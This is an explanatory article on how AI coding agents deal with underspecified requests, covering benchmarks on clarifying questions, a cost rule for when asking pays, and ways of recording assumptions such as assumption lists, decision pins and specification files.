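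Moonwell had two earlier costly price failures. In October 2025, a gap between its price feeds and exchange prices led to $1.7 million of bad debt, according to Protos. In November, a feed valued one wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. An attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The three failures add up to about $7.2 million.

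The November failure can't have come from the missing multiplication that Rekt blames for two of the three failures. Leaving out the ether price makes a token look far too cheap, but wrsETH looked absurdly expensive. In both November and February, Moonwell's programs acted on a price that a simple plausibility check would have rejected. The accounts of the earlier failures don't mention generated code, so the weakness seems to have been there whoever wrote the feed.

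### Agents that extend their own code

Moonwell shows one wrong number in one system. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence on how early choices affect later work. It had 15 agents build programs in stages, using 36 problems split into three to eight checkpoints each, for 196 checkpoints in total. An agent writes a program for the first checkpoint and then has to extend it as new requirements arrive. It never sees the tests. Only its files carry over between checkpoints, so any alternative the agent considered but didn't write down is lost.

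One problem asks for a tool that searches source code according to a list of rules. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python, and a rule that doesn't name a language applies to Python. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and a rule without a language now applies to all three. Two ways of writing the first version would be:

```python
languages = rule.get("languages", ["python"])    # no language means Python
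languages = rule.get("languages", SUPPORTED)     # no language means all supported ones
```

As long as `SUPPORTED` contains only Python, the two lines give the same result for every input, so no test can distinguish them. Once the tool supports JavaScript, they give different results for a rule without a language. The first line then needs a correction, while the second adapts as soon as the list grows. A choice can therefore be invisible when the agent makes it and become important later. Here the agent doesn't have to guess, because the requirements state the default each time.

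Orlanski and colleagues measured success in three ways. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, adds results for newer models in its leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*.

| Measure | Tests that must pass | Best in the paper | Best on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests, including those from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% (GPT-5.5) | 16.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Isolated | All tests for the new checkpoint | 28.1% (GPT-5.5) | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
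| Core | Only tests of behaviour that the requirements mention or show | 67.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

No agent in the paper solved any problem from beginning to end. The newer models have raised the best strict rate by only three checkpoints out of 196.

The difference between the strict and isolated rates comes closest to measuring how much earlier work hurts later results. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but at 26 of those it failed at least one old test, which left 29 where it passed everything. The agent may have carried an early mistake along or broken a feature that used to work, and the published rates don't separate the two.

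The average cost of a checkpoint also rose, to 2.2 times its starting level by the end of a problem. This could be because early choices made later work more expensive, but later checkpoints also involve more code to read and perhaps harder requirements. Separating these causes would have required a comparison group of agents that started the later checkpoints from a well-designed program instead of their own.

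### Tangled code and later failures

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how tangled the programs became. Their measure, "structural erosion", builds on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with every branch. Each function f gets a weight:

mass(f) = complexity of f × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160 / 240, or about 0.67.

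That is close to the average of 0.68 for the agents' programs and well above the average of 0.34 for 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the human projects. In one attempt, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, although one shared helper function would have been enough.

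The comparison with human projects is loose because many of those projects are large and have been maintained for years, while the agents wrote small tools from scratch. But the agents tended to add new cases to existing code when a redesign would have been better, which is one way an early choice survives.

There is less evidence that the tangle causes later failures. A program's erosion had practically no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid tangled and wordy code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The drop in strict rate amounts to 11 checkpoints in a single run, so some of it may be chance. Still, if tangled code were the main reason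 for the failures, the rate should have gone up.

The benchmark is even less informative about silent assumptions, because Orlanski and colleagues tried to remove them by finding and refining ambiguous or underspecified tests while preparing the problems. Agents still had to work out some edge cases, which probably explains part of the wide gap between the core and isolated rates, but most of those failures are likely to be cases the agents missed rather than defensible readings of the specification. A direct measurement would start two copies of an agent from programs that differ in a single early choice, such as the default language in the search tool, and give both the same later requirements. The difference in their costs and failures would measure the effect of that choice.

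## Asking before writing the code

In the shop with the misread delivery dates, a one-line correction ended up requiring a new date format, a new voucher limit and the recalculation of a column of old data. Answering a question before the agent wrote any code would have taken the shop a minute or two. But an agent that asks about everything soon becomes tiresome, and Wu's short programs contained almost four assumptions each, so the agent has to choose which ones are worth asking about.

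### When a question is worth its cost

Asking pays when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the interruption:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the model's reading is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and c is the loss from interrupting the user. Two made-up jobs show how the rule works. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to other work.

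- **A throwaway script.** The user wants a chart from one file and will then delete the program. The model has a 30% chance of misreading the request, and putting it right would take ten minutes. The expected cost of guessing is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, so the agent should guess.
- **A billing job.** The program sends invoices to customers every month. The chance of a misreading is only 5%, but correcting the invoices would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. The expected cost of guessing is 0.05 × 2,400 = 120 minutes, so the agent should ask.

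Dividing both sides by L gives the level of doubt above which a question is worth asking. It is 50% for the script and about 0.2% for the billing job. An agent that uses the same threshold for both will ask too much about the script or too little about the billing job.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that comes close to this rule. Before each action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the user's goal leaves open, and it must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. The prompt comes from a test on simulated household tasks, not on code. The rating is something like p but doesn't include L, so whoever sets the threshold has to account for how bad a mistake would be.

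### What models ask about

*ClarifyCodeBench*, the source of the card-stack example, measures whether models find the right questions. Two doctoral students took 419 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and deleted between one and three details from each. That left one gap in 199 problems, two in 169 and three in 51, or 690 gaps in all. For each gap, the students wrote a key question and took its answer from the deleted text. The test then runs as follows:

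1. The model reads the shortened problem. It must either write the program or ask exactly one question.
2. GPT-4o compares the question with the key questions three times and goes with the majority.
3. If the question matches, the model receives the answer. If not, it is told that the problem isn't ambiguous on that point.
4. This continues until the model writes the program or has used six rounds. Hidden tests based on the full problem then check the program.

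A key question earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points if the model asks it in round i, so it earns 1 point in round one, 0.63 in round two and 0.5 in round three. The score divides the model's total by the most it could have earned in the rounds it used. Suppose a problem has two gaps, and the model asks about one in round one, asks no key question in round two and asks about the other gap in round three. It earns 1.5 of a possible 1.63 points, for a score of 0.92.

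A model that finds one of the two gaps and then starts coding gets a perfect score of 1, because one point is the most it could earn in one round. *ClarifyCodeBench* therefore has a separate score for stopping at the right time. The table gives the number of questions instead, which is easier to interpret. Filling every gap would take 1.65 questions per problem on average.

| Model | Questions per problem | Score for key questions | Programs that pass after the questions | Programs that pass with the full problem |
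|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

These rates are low for models explicitly told to ask about ambiguities. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before replying didn't help; it asked 0.24 questions per problem. Problems with several gaps were the hardest. The best model asked both key questions in only 8% of the problems that had two.

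Whether the models asked also depended on what was missing. Three of them asked about numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, every time it was missing. They asked about missing units two-thirds of the time. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. This may be because writing code to print a number requires choosing a format, whereas a missing tie-break rule is noticeable only to someone who thinks of an input with a tie.

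Terminology and output format are the most common types of gap, but some categories seem to contain only a few cases. Three models share a rate of 66.7%, which would match two cases out of three, and 12.5% could be one case out of eight. The differences between types therefore suggest where models struggle, but they aren't a reliable ranking.

### Vague reports about real software

Unlike a programming puzzle, a bug report for a large project comes with existing code that the agent can search for clues. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in this setting, using an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from public software projects. The vagueness is synthetic, because it was made by cutting detail from the original issues.

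The study examines separately whether a model notices missing information, asks a well-aimed question, and uses the answer. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% over the same models working without it. This is evidently a relative gain, so a model that went from solving 20% of the issues to solving 35% would have improved by about that much.

*The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026), a blog post about the study, summarises the main result by saying that agents "almost never" ask for clarification when instructions are ambiguous. This is consistent with how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved on the programming problems, but it is a second-hand description and cannot replace a measured rate.

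### Ways of deciding when to ask

The simplest method, direct prompting, tells the model to ask if something is unclear and otherwise to write the program. Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews what the first is about to do and asks for clarification where needed. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a trained classifier to decide whether a request is unclear. If the classifier finds that it is, a model trained to write clarifying questions writes one.

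All of these rely on a judgement about the request. ClarifyGPT relies on disagreement between sampled programs, so it misses an ambiguity whenever the programs all follow the same reading. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, combine the two approaches:

1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It keeps adding to the list until two rounds in a row produce nothing new, or it reaches a limit.
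2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and questions that the request already answers. To drop one as answered, it must cite the passage with the answer.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other. All six run on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. A question survives if, on some input, at least two programs from one group agree on a result and at least two from the other group agree on a different one.
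5. The model asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five. After each reply, it checks which of the others still need asking.

For the request to remove duplicate occurrences, three programs would keep one copy of each repeated number and three would remove every copy. The two groups give different results on any list with a repeated number, so a question about that choice remains.

CONTRA catches this ambiguity even if the model's code would always keep the first copy by default, because the third step has the model write both versions. The model only has to generate the question. The majority vote also filters out some false alarms, since a bug in one program out of three doesn't count as a difference.

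Fang and colleagues compared four methods on the 419 ClarifyCodeBench problems and 80 complete ones, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The question columns below are averages over the four models. The last two columns cover the only models whose finished programs they report on.

| Method | Key questions asked | Questions that were key ones | Programs that pass, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programs that pass, GPT-5.5 |
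|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 19.3% | 41.6% | 56.1% | 62.5% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 23.6% | 33.0% | 55.5% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28.3% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% | 57.3% | 64.6% |

CONTRA asked twice as many of the key questions as direct prompting did, and a slightly smaller share of its questions were wasted. Yet its share of correct programs was only 1.2 percentage points higher than the next best method's with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.6 points higher with GPT-5.5. The percentages fit a total of 328 problems, which would make these leads four problems and two, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

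Better questions may have helped so little because CONTRA checks whether an answer would change the program, but not how likely the model is to guess that answer correctly. If GPT-5.5 would usually have guessed right, asking produces few additional correct programs. Some of the problems may also be in the models' training data, which would make the deleted details easier to guess. A company's own billing rules are unlikely to be in that data, so questions might help more with those, though this experiment can't show it.

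The lists from the first step contained most of the key questions. About half passed the checks, and the models ended up asking 38%. Models can evidently think of many of the right questions when prompted to list everything that might be unclear, but they have trouble picking them out from the rest.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

A developer can also train a model to ask better questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions about software issues for a separate coding agent. That agent solved 43.8% of 700 issues when it had the full descriptions and 23.7% after the researchers removed some of the information.

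CLARITI learned from examples and then from rewards. Each set of questions could earn credit for four qualities:

- **New information.** The issue doesn't already contain the answers.
- **Variety.** The questions are specific to the issue and differ from one another.
- **Answerability.** The original issue contains the answers, which suggests that the person who reported it would know them. "Share the stack trace" passes, but a question about the order in which internal components run usually doesn't.
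- **Usefulness.** The questions ask for the kinds of information that had most helped the agent in earlier runs, above all error messages.

The training process checked these in order, and questions that failed a check earned nothing, even if they would have done well on the later ones. In the final test, on 250 shortened issues, a simulated user answered from the full text:

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
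|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by three issues, so the two are about equally good. More importantly, CLARITI needed about 40% fewer questions and recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing details.

Even so, the full issue contained the answer to only about 37% of its questions. If real users are no better informed, the left side of the cost rule shrinks accordingly, because a question that nobody can answer interrupts the user without preventing any errors. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that such questions harm the agent by filling its instructions with useless text. Their evidence is that a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerability solved only 24.4% of the issues. But 34.1% of that version's questions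 were answerable, about the same as the 33.9% for GPT-5 Nano, whose questions led to 29.6% of the issues being solved, so something else must also have lowered that version's result.

The reward for usefulness also depends on the paper's claim that the details people leave out most often aren't the ones that help most, which needs checking. According to the paper's text, 65% of vague issues lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but its table has these figures the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful detail and the one most often missing.

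### Questions at the start of a whole project

Questions matter more when an agent builds an entire product from a short request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent may question a simulated client without limit. It then builds the software alone, since real clients may not be available throughout a long project. A task succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

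GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 of the 100 tasks. For two weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions | Questions before the work starts | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made a much larger difference here than it did for the programming problems. Part of GPT-5.6 Luna's 43-point gain probably came from learning the client's conventions. The tests rely on a specific way of starting the program and a specific output format, and the agent's instructions tell it to ask the client about both. An agent that can't ask may build sensible software and still fail because a command has the wrong name.

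After the questions, a separate copy of each agent explained the requirements in its own words. The explanation was wrong for 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. Misunderstood answers account for some errors, but they can't explain why agents succeeded so much more often with complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and graded the explanations in every run, including those in which it was also the agent.

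An agent can save the client's time by putting several questions in one message. ClarifyCodeBench doesn't allow this, but *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) does. It contains 2,250 ambiguous versions of programming tasks. The agent GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions and recovered 95% of the missing details, each after an average of 1.5 exchanges. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one detail and identified the next only after the reply. It recovered 64%, each after an average of 2.4 exchanges.

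Grouping questions into one message saves the user time, because most of the time a question takes is the interruption. If an interruption takes five minutes and each answer one minute, three separate questions take 18 minutes and three in one message take eight. A doubt too small to justify an interruption may still be worth adding to a message the agent is going to send anyway.

ClarEval also found that vague terms, such as "clean up", were harder to handle than missing information. GPT-4o's code passed the tests for 6.7% of tasks with a vague term and about 10% of those with a missing goal or constraint. The gap is small, but it makes sense that a model would notice a missing detail more easily than a familiar word with two meanings.

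### The case against frequent questions

Models that ask more also tend to ask more needless questions. In Ambig-DS's one-question test, most agents asked about clear tasks nearly as often as about ambiguous ones unless they faced a penalty. Fang and colleagues ran two coding tools on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. OpenHands asked 8.4% of the key questions and Claude Code 6.3%, but OpenHands also asked questions on 32.5% of the complete problems, compared with 5% for Claude Code. Users who keep getting pointless questions may stop reading even the useful ones carefully.

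The project's files already answer many of the questions an agent might ask. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment could have learned from the logs that the first payment had usually gone through. Asking the user about that would have taken time and might have produced a worse answer, since the user may never have looked at the logs. A classifier given only the request can't separate such questions from necessary ones. Agents should therefore search the project's files before asking, though a search takes computing time and can turn up outdated documents.

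Unattended work is a harder problem. If an agent has a question at two in the morning and the user wakes up at nine, the agent has to wait seven hours for an answer. Asking at the start avoids some of these delays. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed an average of 69% of the later requirements in the first quarter of the exchange. The other 31% came up afterwards, when an agent working alone would have had to guess.

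### Proceeding and stating the assumption

An agent can also make the most likely choice, keep working and tell the user what it chose. The user only has to read a sentence. This fails when the choice is wrong and does damage before anyone reads that sentence.

The two made-up jobs show when a note stating the assumption is better than asking. Suppose the note takes half a minute to read, the user spots a wrong assumption in time in half of cases, and correcting it then takes two minutes. For the script, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.3 minutes. In the last row, a minute of delay counts the same as a minute of work.

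| Job | Ask and wait | Guess silently | Guess and state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Billing job, user at the desk | 5 minutes | 120 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Billing job, user asleep for seven hours | 425 minutes | 120 minutes | 61 minutes |

Stating the assumption beats silence in every row because the note takes so little time. It beats asking when a mistake is quick to fix or the user is away. The result for the billing job depends heavily on how often the user catches the mistake. If the agent leaves its note where someone has to approve it before the invoices go out, the 61 minutes could fall to a few minutes.

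Agents rarely write notes that would let a user do this. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, make 40 small changes to six Python projects. The agent mentioned 70 decisions in its final reports, but only two entries explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what the alternatives were. With a plug-in based on CONTRA, 31 of 67 entries explained all three. The plug-in also had a model review the code without seeing the agent's report, and this review supplied 116 of the 262 decisions that the plug-in listed.

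About 130 seconds after a one-line request to add support for the Brotli compression format, the plug-in produced a report listing five decisions. One was that the feature would not work with an older library version that the project still accepted. That is useful to know, but a busy developer might not read five decisions for such a short request. The study measured how complete the reports were, but not how many wrong choices developers would catch with them.

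### Learning a user's habits

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask the same question twice. If a data scientist always uses "normalize" to mean rescaling to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the assistant could learn this and stop using the other common method, which rescales values to the range from 0 to 1.

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 ambiguous tasks from simulated users, each of whom left out the same kinds of detail every time. Models attempted the tasks with and without records of five earlier sessions with the same user. The records raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points across 12 models. The share solved within eight replies rose by only 6.8 points, so the records mainly helped models solve tasks in fewer replies.

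Much of this improvement may have little to do with knowing the user. For three models, Xu and colleagues also supplied records from other users. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the first reply:

| Model | No records | Other users' records | Same user's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

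GPT-5.5 showed more than nine tenths of its gain even when it was given other users' histories. It probably learned from them what the tasks were like, or that it should write code straight away. Only GLM-5.2 gained much from having the right user's history.

The scoring also favours guessing, because a wrong program and a question each use up one reply. A wrong guess is about as bad as a question when the code is a throwaway script, but it is worse when the code is a billing job.

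A remembered habit can also become a silent assumption. The simulated users never changed their habits, but a real data scientist might want a different kind of normalization for a new project. If the assistant applied the old kind without saying so, the user would have no reason to expect the error. Adding "normalized as in your last project" to the reply would give the user a chance to object.

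## Recording assumptions and decisions alongside the code

A note in the chat, such as "normalized as in your last project", helps the user who reads it that day. But a colleague who takes over the program a year later won't see it, and neither will the next coding agent, which usually starts from the files. If a choice will matter after the conversation ends, the model should therefore record it in a file next to the code.

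### Named values in one file

The cheapest record is a configuration file that gives each assumed value a name, a source and a reason. For the shop whose two-day deliveries seemed to take 61 days, it might look like this:

```python
# assumptions.py
DATE_FORMAT = "%d/%m/%Y"    # Day first. Source: settings page of the order system
VOUCHER_AFTER_DAYS = 14     # Source: customer service. Reason: the shop promises 10 days
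WEIGHT_UNIT = "kg"          # GUESS. No value in the file rules out pounds
```

The shop's programs import these names instead of hard-coding the values, and the comments mark which values are guesses. Someone can search the file for "GUESS" before the first voucher goes out.

Recording an assumption as a named constant works best when the choice is a single value. A rule such as "the first candidate wins a tie" has no value to name, and a library's default is easy to leave out. Comments don't affect how code runs, so they can't prevent another program from using its own date format, such as `"%m/%d/%Y"`. An agent can also record only the assumptions it notices making.

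### A list of assumptions linked to the code

AssumptionMiner, the tool that Wu built, has a model search finished code for assumptions. For the login program that hashes passwords with MD5, the process goes like this:

1. A model receives the request and the code. Its instructions are to list every design decision that the request doesn't require and to name a realistic alternative for each.
2. The model returns a record for each decision. The one for MD5 has a category (security), a description, a reason, alternatives such as bcrypt, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity.
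3. The tool links the record to the code. It looks for words from the record in the parts of the program that suit the category, then narrows the match to a few lines. Here it finds the function `hash_password`.
4. The developer sees the record as a coloured card beside the code and can accept, reject or edit it. Suppose the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a stronger method.
5. A model receives the revised record, the function and five lines of context on either side. It rewrites the hashing and leaves the code for sessions and failed logins alone.

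Wu says the model produces the list together with the code, but the published algorithm starts from existing code. The reason in each record is therefore a plausible explanation written afterward, and may not reflect how the model arrived at the choice.

### How complete the list is

Wu compared the tool's lists with 676 reference assumptions for the 180 programs in the benchmark. Precision is the share of listed assumptions that match a reference assumption, and recall is the share of reference assumptions that the tool found. F1 combines the two:

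F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect list and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. The best result without GPT-4o came from combining the lists of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The combined lists had a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.816.

That F1 of 0.816 is no evidence that the models understood the code, because an entry counts as correct if its category matches, whatever its description. A tool could ignore the code and list one assumption each about input validation, error policy, performance and data format for every program. These categories occur in 86, 81, 76 and 75% of the programs, so about 572 of the tool's 720 entries would count as correct. Its precision would be about 0.79 and its recall about 0.85, for an F1 of 0.82.

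Wu also reports a stricter score, which counts a description only if it names the same decision as the reference. The combined models score 0.66. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the entries would be wrong and about a third of the reference assumptions would be missing. The score is approximate because a program checks whether two descriptions match, and its results agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 test pairs. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had also written the reference lists.

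The models' lists omitted some assumptions and invented others. Models overlooked the line `users = {}`, which keeps all user accounts in memory, so the accounts are lost when the program restarts. In another case, the model listed the assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. Inventing an assumption like this is worse than omitting one, because a developer who trusts the list will believe in a protection that doesn't exist. Wu suggests requiring the model to point to evidence in the code before it lists a security assumption.

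Security is also the category with the least data. GPT-4o found three of the benchmark's five security assumptions and listed four others that matched nothing in the benchmark. The models in the study date from 2024, so current ones may well produce better lists.

### When a revision breaks something else

Wu also tested step 5 by changing one assumption in each of the 180 programs. The first column of numbers gives the edit distance, which is the number of characters that have to change divided by the length of the longer version.

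| How GPT-4o made the change | Edit distance | Programs that still compile |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, after the developer rewrites the request | 0.57 | 100% |
| From scratch, with the revised assumption added | 0.55 | 100% |
| By editing the program with all of the code in view | 0.31 | 100% |
| With AssumptionMiner, linked lines only | 0.24 | 83% |

AssumptionMiner made the smallest edits but broke 30 of the 180 programs. Wu attributes most of these failures to cascading edits, where one revision affects code linked to another assumption. In the login program, the code that returns `False` for a wrong password relied on the MD5 steps. The switch to bcrypt changed those steps, but the tool didn't revise the code that depended on them.

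Compiling is also weak evidence that the revised code works, because it shows only that the syntax is valid. Wu ran no tests on the revised code. On these figures, a developer would do better to use the list to find the assumption and then have a model edit the whole program. Editing the whole program changes slightly more text but is much less likely to break the code.

The links are often inaccurate. For the 109 assumptions that developers checked, the tool found roughly the right lines 57% of the time. A plain keyword search did so 61% of the time, and having a model locate the lines raised the rate to 64%.

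A revision can affect more than the code. If the login system already has users, their stored MD5 hashes won't match the new bcrypt ones, and they can't log in until the developer adds a way to convert them. This is another reason to review the list before the program is in use. Wu hasn't yet tested whether developers make better decisions with such a list.

### Decision pins

AssumptionMiner's records are text, so a developer can't run one to find out whether the code still follows it. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, proposes a record that a computer can check, called a decision pin. The paper's example is a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius:

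1. A model lists the questions that the request leaves open. One of them is what to do with a negative radius.
2. For this question, it writes two throwaway programs that give different answers. One raises an error if the radius is negative, and the other puts the number into the formula anyway.
3. It proposes an input, and the system runs both programs to check that the results differ. A radius of 3.5 would not do, because both programs return about 179.59. With −2, one raises an error and the other returns −33.51.
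4. A person looks at the input and the two results and picks one.
5. The system stores the question, the input and the chosen result.

If the person chose the error, the finished pin contains the issue ("treatment of a negative radius"), an input (`volume_sphere(-2)`) and the chosen behavior ("raises ValueError"). The system can add the pin to the start of a later request as an instruction. After a model has written the real function, the system runs the same input as a test. A team that writes its rules in prose has to write matching tests separately and keep them consistent with the rules.

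A pin for the shop's dates could be an ordinary test:

```python
def test_day_comes_first():
    # Decision: the order system writes the day before the month
    assert delivery_days("03/04/2026", "05/04/2026") == 2    # month first gives 61
```

ClarifyGPT and CONTRA also look for inputs that distinguish one reading of a request from another, but they use them only to decide what to ask the user. A pin keeps the input with the user's answer, so later versions of the code can be checked for the wrong reading.

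The check in step 3 matters because a model can identify the right question and still propose a useless example. One model suggested `smallest_num([3, 1, 2])` to show whether a function reorders the list it receives, but that call returns 1 either way. A useful test would have to inspect the list after the call.

### How well the pins worked

Mitsui tested the method with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 small Python tasks based on MBPP. Each task leaves one chosen question open and comes with two reference programs meant to differ only on that question. Mitsui could therefore test a pin by running code, without asking another model to judge it.

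| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model found an input that separates the two reference programs | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| The system kept the input, and it still works if all errors count as the same result | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| The input separates the programs because of the intended question | 34 of 40 (85%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Without the two throwaway programs, one of the models would have found six fewer inputs and the other one fewer.

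To test the pins as checks, Mitsui had the models write 703 programs without any rule about the open question. Mitsui then classified each program by the reading it followed, once using the pin's input and once using the benchmark's own input. The two classifications agreed for 96% of Claude Sonnet 5's programs and 97% of GPT-5.5's. These figures measure agreement between two single-input tests, which can both be wrong about the same program.

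Mitsui read all 24 programs on which the pin and the benchmark's input disagreed, and the errors show what one input can miss. Ten correct programs failed a pin because one of the reference programs had an unrelated bug. Four others had no code for negative numbers and crashed by accident, but they passed as if they had rejected negative numbers deliberately, because the comparison treats every error alike. In the remaining ten cases, the pin was right and the benchmark's input was wrong.

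A pin given as an instruction makes a measurable difference only if the model would otherwise have made another choice. This was true of 10 tasks for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 for GPT-5.5. On these tasks, the models followed the pin in all 210 attempts, half of which also included eleven unrelated rules. But the instruction contained the same input that the test used, so this shows only that the models can copy an answer they have seen.

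Mitsui therefore ran a harder experiment, on inputs that the pin didn't mention. The models followed the pin on all 19 tasks available for this comparison and a general prose rule on 18. A prose rule that stated exactly when it applied also worked on all 19, so pins were no better than clear prose as instructions, but they also provide a test.

### How vague rules went wrong

The general rule that caused the trouble required code to raise an exception for "invalid input", such as negative values, values out of range and values of the wrong type. The rule was ambiguous because it didn't fully define what counts as invalid, leaving that to the model.

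Sometimes the model applied the rule too narrowly. One function compares a list of colours with a list of patterns. Given two colours and three patterns, it returned `False` in three of five attempts, although the decision was that lists of unequal length are invalid. Another function checks whether a number is in the Woodall sequence, which starts with 1, 7 and 23. Given 0, it also returned `False` in three of five attempts, which many programmers would prefer, since 0 isn't a Woodall number.

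The rule about invalid input overrode another decision when the models applied it too broadly. A function for octagonal numbers was supposed to accept decimals, so `octagonal_number(3.5)` should return 29.75. Given only the rule about keeping the number's type, both models wrote a function that did this. When Mitsui supplied all twelve rules, both models wrote functions that treated 3.5 as the wrong type and raised an error. Removing the rule about invalid input restored 29.75, but removing any one of the ten other rules did not.

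Mitsui then showed each model the rules and asked which ones conflicted with the rule about number types. Neither named the rule about invalid input in five attempts. Running the saved input immediately reveals the problem, because it returns an error instead of 29.75.

This is a reason to run every old pin whenever someone adds a rule, but Mitsui couldn't test whether that helps because conflicts were too rare. Even rules written to contradict earlier decisions changed the result in only 3 of 51 cases. But the tasks share no code, and decisions in a real project may conflict more often.

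The larger gap is that the study didn't measure how long people need to choose between two results, or how often they would choose wrongly. Only 37 to 40% of the questions that passed the check in step 3 concerned the point that Mitsui had left open. Some of the others may have been worth asking, but they all take time to answer. The study also didn't test whether a system can recognise that a new request raises an old question. Nor did it test how to update a pin after someone changes their mind, and an outdated pin would reject correct code.

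AssumptionMiner and decision pins both come from single-author preprints that study short functions. Mitsui, an independent researcher, had Claude write the code for the experiments and run them, and plans to release the data with the final version of the paper.

### Specification files

Teams have begun to keep broader records. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent first write a file describing what the software should do, and the agent then works from it. *Introducing Consort* (2026) traces the recent growth of the practice to tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, launched in September 2025, and Amazon's Kiro, which became generally available that November.

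Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, uses the term "spec-first" for writing the specification before the code, "spec-anchored" for keeping the two in sync, and "spec-as-source" for treating the specification as the main product and generating the code from it. A spec-first file that nobody updates records what someone originally wanted, which may no longer be what the program does.

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, analysed discussions on Reddit and examined 266 active public repositories. In those repositories, 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded change. A single recorded change doesn't prove that a file is out of date, because some tools start a new file for each change and moving a file hides its earlier history.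 But interviewees also described files that went stale as the code changed.

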